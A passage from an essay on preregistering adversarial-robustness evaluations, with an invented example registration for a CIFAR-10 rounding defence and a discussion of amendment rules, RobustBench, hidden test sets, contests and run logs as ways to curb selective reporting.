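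AI researchers sometimes pre-register their work, as Reuel and colleagues did with the literature review behind their framework. But the count of zero suggests that benchmark developers seldom advertise such plans, which fits the absence of registered reports from the journals that Gundersen checked. To estimate how many evaluators write plans in advance, researchers would have to search the general registries and ask a random sample of evaluators about plans they didn't file there.

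Evaluators often omit even the criteria they used to judge a result. Falsify read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish how they interpret their scores, and found only three in which a reader could work out what separated a good result from a bad one. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, but it published its verdict on each document so that others can dispute it. A timestamp cannot help if a report never states the criterion, because readers have nothing to compare with the plan.

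## What a robustness registry would contain, and the alternatives to it

A registered attack configuration must be precise enough to compare with the finished paper but leave room for attacks nobody has thought of yet. It therefore needs three kinds of entry: fixed entries, which authors must follow exactly; minimums, which they may exceed; and procedures, which set out how they will make later decisions, such as when to stop looking for new attacks.

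### An example of a registration

The example registration below uses an invented team, defence and numbers. The defence adds a layer that rounds a CIFAR-10 classifier's internal values, which the team hopes will erase small adversarial changes. Rounding has no usable gradient, so standard attacks could fail even if the model is not robust.

| Entry | What the team registers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
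| Claim | The defended model has a higher robust accuracy than the baseline | Fixed |
| Model | The hash of the saved model and its code | Fixed |
| Threat model | The attacker wants any wrong label and knows the whole model, including the rounding layer | Fixed |
| Norm and perturbation limit | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Fixed |
| Test inputs | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images | Fixed |
| Score | An image counts only if the model classifies it correctly unaltered and after every attack | Fixed |
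| Baseline | The same network without the rounding layer, with the same adversarial training | Fixed |
| Earlier runs | AutoAttack on four earlier versions of the model, using 1,000 of the test images | Fixed |
| Reporting | Every attack run on the final model, including failed ones | Fixed |
| Standard attacks | All of AutoAttack, plus projected gradient descent with 100 steps of 2/255 and 10 restarts, from a named version of a named library | Minimum |
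| Adaptive attack | The same gradient descent, using an approximate gradient for the rounding layer | Minimum |
| Further search | Two outside researchers look for better attacks, with 80 working hours and 500 GPU hours | Procedure |
| Check on the attacks | The adaptive attack must first break 95% of images on a control model that has the rounding layer but no adversarial training | Procedure |
| Warning sign | If an attack without gradients breaks many images that the gradient attacks missed, the team reruns it with 30 restarts and looks for a fault in the others | Procedure |

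The number and size of the steps match the default settings that Talluri used. The plan also has to name the library, because implementations of the same attack differ greatly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* scored attacks by how close they came to the best known result at every perturbation size. One of the gradient attacks used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another.

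The wording of the score entry avoids the ambiguity of "worst-case accuracy". *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* does not resolve this ambiguity, because it defines its worst case as the minimum accuracy across a suite of attacks.

The same paper shows how authors can derive an adaptive attack from a defence's design. The paper's model contains a step whose output can jump when a prediction changes, which disrupts gradient attacks. The paper therefore attacks two smoother stand-ins for the model, tests the resulting images on the real one, and adds an attack that needs no gradients. Authors could register this whole plan before running any of the attacks.

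The warning sign is adapted from RobustBench, where Croce and colleagues flag a model if AutoAttack's one gradient-free attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. The model that prompted this rule had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and the gradient-free attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.4%.

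The entry for earlier runs follows the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They also confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Robustness researchers usually attack early versions of a model while developing it, so a list of those attacks is more informative than a statement that the final test has not begun. Researchers can lie in both, as Vaccaro acknowledges.

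### The amendment rule and four test cases

Authors could change any entry, provided they date the change, explain it and report it beside the original plan. The explanation should state which results they had already seen. If they can still carry out the original plan, they should publish the results of both the original and the changed plan.

Some researchers already do something similar. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) froze its plan in a code repository before the experiments, then dated and justified the few later amendments. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reprints its four frozen protocols in full, including amendments, and a program checked the reprint word for word against the originals.

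**An attack fails for technical reasons.** Suppose the adaptive attack fails on every image against both the rounding defence and the control model. The attack itself is evidently not working, so the team replaces it and reports both versions. This decision is credible because the team set the control-model check in advance.

*The Fly That Stopped* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems), used preset checks that could void runs regardless of their results. When a program updated itself during the experiment and caused failures, one of these checks halted the work. A reviewer countersigned the decision to discard the affected runs, and the experiment resumed with automatic updates turned off.

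A team might also call an attack faulty because it succeeded. The team could be right, for example if a bug let the attack change colour values by more than 8/255. But removing the attack would improve the team's own result, so the team should publish the altered images and let readers measure the changes.

If a reviewer asks for another attack, the team adds it, records the request as the reason, and runs it on the baseline too. Suppose robust accuracy under the registered attacks is 50% for the defence and 46% for the baseline, and the new attack lowers these to 47% and 45%. The paper reports both pairs of figures, so readers can see that the defence's advantage has halved.

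**Somebody publishes a stronger attack midway.** The team may add this attack under the same conditions. If it does not, it has still kept to its plan, but its result may be out of date by the time the paper appears. The amendment rule cannot solve this, but a conference could require authors to run any major attack published at least two months before the submission deadline, or explain why they had not. If the team runs the new attack but omits it because it lowered the score, that is outcome switching, since the team promised in its registration to report every attack.

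**The team shrinks the perturbation limit after poor results.** At 8/255, the defence scores 35% and the baseline 46%. The team then tries 4/255, where the defence scores 68% and the baseline 66%. It may publish the second comparison only beside the first, and must explain that it chose the smaller limit after the defence had lost at the larger one. The registered claim has failed. The result at 4/255 is exploratory, and the team would need to retest it on a newly trained model or fresh images before presenting it as confirmed.

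The rule thus allows even a self-serving change but removes most of the benefit of making it. It does not help if the team tested at 8/255 before registering and then registered 4/255.

### Exploratory work and embargoes

Robustness research depends on unplanned discoveries, so a registry should not make them harder to publish. Vaccaro addresses the same worry for experiments on AI agents by letting researchers explore freely as long as they label the work as exploratory. Under a robustness registry, researchers could publish a new jailbreak they found by trial and error, with examples and its success rate on the requests they used to develop it. They would need to register only if they wanted to present a success rate on fresh requests as a confirmed result.

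Researchers who are unsure which settings matter can also register a range of them. Vaccaro ran a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned earlier, under 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A team that registers such a range commits to reporting all of it, so it cannot pick out three models that happen to agree and call the result general.

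Publishing a plan early can also do harm. Rivals could copy the idea, and developers could block that particular attack without making their model more robust. If the target is a product in use, the plan could help criminals too. A registry could therefore keep the plan under embargo and show only the team's name and the deposit date. The plan would become public with the paper or after, say, 12 months, whichever came first. The registry could extend the embargo if a company had not yet fixed a serious weakness.

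The registry would have to publish every plan eventually, including those for abandoned projects, so that a team could not reveal only its successful one. An embargo also prevents outsiders from criticising a plan while the authors can still improve it. Confidential reviewers could criticise it instead, but they might be the authors' competitors.

### Who would enforce the plan and compare it with the paper

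*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration and that venues and reviewers would both have to agree to a mandate. Vaccaro suggests that conferences and journals could at least ask authors whether they preregistered a study and, if not, why. They could also create a separate track for preregistered work.

Conferences have the most direct sanction because they can refuse a paper that has no valid registry entry. In medicine, the same threat greatly increased the number of registered trials, although editors often made exceptions. But conferences see the work only after it is finished, and authors can still post a rejected paper online. Funders can reach researchers before the experiments begin, and Vaccaro proposes that they make preregistration a condition of grants. That would not affect companies that pay for their own research, including the developers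 of the most widely used language models.

Checking that an entry exists is easy, but comparing it with the paper takes much longer, and reviewers in medicine seldom did it. A conference would do better to assign this comparison to a dedicated checker and require authors to submit a table of differences between the plan and the paper.

Software could prepare the comparison between a registration and its paper. *RegCheck* lets users choose which features to compare, retrieves the relevant passages from both documents, and uses a language model to check whether they differ. It shows the passages beside each verdict and can return a verdict of insufficient evidence. In a demonstration with an invented diabetes trial, it flagged a change in the kidney-function threshold for excluding patients from 30 to 45 mL/min. In a robustness paper, a similarly small numerical change would be running 50 attack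 steps instead of the registered 100. RegCheck's developers do not yet guarantee that its verdicts are accurate, and they leave people to judge whether a deviation matters.

Checking would be easier if authors registered the settings in a file that their attack program reads. *Can a search hold its own bar?* used automated tests to confirm that each experiment matched the frozen plan. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, also enforced a frozen plan with software. An early analysis nevertheless found a very large difference between two language models (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). The difference came almost entirely from an output limit that had cut off one model's longer replies. The automated checks missed this error, but a critical review of the completed analysis caught it.

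*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a similar failure. In one of its studies, a language model audited the wrong program in 384 readings. Every automated check passed because the checks only confirmed that the program was the same in all conditions. Software can find differences between a plan and a run, but it will miss a mistake that affects both unless somebody has thought to test for it.

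### What it would cost small groups

Writing the plan would probably take hours or days, but nobody has measured this for robustness papers. Running the required attacks could cost far more. A full AutoAttack run on one common type of CIFAR-10 model has taken about 12 hours on a single GPU, and comparing the model with a baseline doubles the work. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the 500 hours of further search in the illustration would cost $1,000, plus payment for the two outside researchers.

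Small groups already test on fewer images to save compute. Besides its reduced CIFAR-10 test, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only 5,000 images from the larger ImageNet dataset for this reason. A registry could allow smaller samples if it drew them itself. If robust accuracy is 50%, testing on 2,500 random images (a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set) gives a standard error of one percentage point, which is precise enough for many claims.

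Testing on far fewer images would be a poor way to save money, because the scores would be less reliable. In a tutorial for the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues run two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 50 images and measure a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model scores 59.53% under all four attacks on the full test set. Extra attacks cannot raise the score on the same images, so the 50 images must have been harder for this model than the test set as a whole.

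Requiring the same computing budget from everyone would favour large companies. A registry could instead set a low minimum and display each team's budget prominently, or fund outside attackers to test a random selection of entries. Comparing the plan with the paper need not add much expense, since RegCheck is free to use online. It can also run on a researcher's own computer, which keeps unpublished manuscripts private.

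### RobustBench

RobustBench already fixes many of the choices that a registry would record. On each of its CIFAR-10 leaderboards, it tests every model with the same attacks on the same images at the same perturbation limit. The ImageNet leaderboard works the same way, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The organisers run the evaluations themselves. If a model's authors report an AutoAttack result but have not sent the model, the organisers may list it temporarily and mark the entry as unverified.

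This stops authors from raising their leaderboard score by shrinking the perturbation limit, dropping an attack or choosing easy images. They can still do all three in their own paper. They can also train ten versions of a model and submit the one that scores best.

The organisers accept a model only if it generally has usable gradients, gives the same output each time and does not run an optimisation procedure to classify an image. They consider standard attacks too unreliable for other models. The invented rounding defence would therefore not qualify. Excluded defences like this one most need adaptive attacks, and the researchers who propose them have the most freedom to choose weak attacks.

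RobustBench supplements AutoAttack by inviting outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, and a separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation. Outsiders can therefore expose an attack that the authors omitted, whether deliberately or because they never thought of it. But someone has to run the attack, and RobustML has received too few outside evaluations to stay current.

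The leaderboard does less to constrain papers that propose attacks, because researchers can choose which of its models to attack and how many attempts to allow. Researchers have often tested new attacks on the same two well-known defences, and Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may now be overfitted to them. On one of these defences, the results of the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points.

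### Hidden test data

If an independent body keeps the test inputs secret, authors cannot choose favourable ones or adjust a model until it does well on them. In July, NIST (2026) launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Organisations can submit unpublished datasets with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment, applies the same measures to every model and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

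NIST's evaluation programme is voluntary and still small. It began with three tests and results from one model. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, the first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they do not measure resistance to attack. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting models to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

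The host of a robustness benchmark could hide the test images or harmful requests until the authors had submitted their model. This would stop them from switching test inputs and make it much harder to register after seeing the results. But authors who ran the attacks themselves could still drop one, change the budget or replace the judge. The host could prevent this by running a fixed suite of attacks, but these would not adapt to a new defence. A proper adaptive test would need attackers with full access to the model, which a company may not want to grant.

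Hidden inputs also become less secret with use, because a developer who submits many versions and sees a score each time can gradually tune a model to them. The host would have to limit submissions, replace the inputs regularly or publish every score.

### Independent attackers and contests

Outside attackers gain nothing from making a defence look strong, so they have no reason to omit an attack that works. If the developers have frozen the model and stated their threat model, an independent team can show that the defence's robustness was overstated without knowing whether the cause was weak attacks, coding errors or selective reporting.

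In a contest, the organisers set the limit, the inputs and the scoring before anyone competes, so neither side can alter them after a bad result. NeurIPS hosted contests for robust image models in 2017 and 2018. NIST now runs a programme called GenAI in which some teams generate synthetic content, some try to detect it and some work on prompts.

But contests have closing dates, so the two NeurIPS contests could identify only the defences that were best at the time, as Croce and colleagues point out. A stronger attack might have appeared the following month. Entrants can also try many methods privately and submit the best. That matters little for a prize awarded on hidden inputs, but it can mislead readers if a team later describes its method as the only one it tried.

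Independent attackers are also scarce, and they may choose famous defences or ones that look easy to break, leaving most papers untested. If they publish only successful attacks, readers will not know which other defences withstood a serious attempt. A registry would help here too, since it could record failed attacks as well as successful ones.

### Released code and run logs

Complete logs let readers check what an attack did. *AdversariaLLM* saves every sequence of tokens sent to the model, including the system message and chat template, along with all the settings needed to repeat the run. A companion program implements 13 judges and warns users when their setup differs from the one in earlier work. This makes it difficult to misreport the number of steps, the judge or the prompts in a published run.

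Logs can also show errors that a written plan would not show, such as the mishandled space token that made GCG look weaker against Llama 2. But even with complete settings, results can vary slightly between computers because of small numerical differences.

The log of a published run does not show what else the authors tried. Vaccaro makes this point in reply to the argument that open code is enough for AI research because others can cheaply repeat the experiments. Repeating the final run confirms its result, but readers would not know whether the authors had first tried fifty prompts or three other judges. Reviewers could search for better or worse settings themselves, but few have the time or money.

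### Whether a registry would add enough

One argument against a registry is that anyone with access to a saved model can attack it again, whereas nobody can go back after a clinical trial and measure an outcome that the investigators never recorded. For a user, it matters more whether a defence works than whether its developers planned their tests honestly. The researchers who retested published defences found serious weaknesses without registered plans, and the effort of running a registry might be better spent on more retests.

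This argument is strongest for image classifiers that meet RobustBench's conditions. The leaderboard already fixes the main settings, and the organisers can run the tests themselves rather than trust the authors. Registration would add little except a record of other versions and norms the team tried.

The argument is weaker where outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. A company may withdraw or alter a hosted language model, an attack may need months of computing, and a group of human attackers will not behave the same way twice. Researchers who propose attacks on language models also largely choose their own number of attempts, requests and judge. In these cases, a plan could record choices that readers could not otherwise reconstruct.

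Registration would also make the other measures more useful. Outside attackers need a clear claim to test, with a threat model that researchers can't redefine after their defence is broken. Readers of a run log need a plan to compare it with so they can notice missing attacks. But without access to the model, hidden inputs or independent attackers, readers of a plan still have to take the researchers' word.

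A sensible trial would therefore start with expensive tests of language models and with defences that RobustBench excludes. A conference could randomly assign willing teams either to register a plan or to follow its usual rules, then give both groups the same independent retest. If registered papers overstated their results less than unregistered ones, the trial would show that registration does more than add paperwork. It would also show how many hours the plans took to write and whether registered teams ran fewer adaptive attacks.
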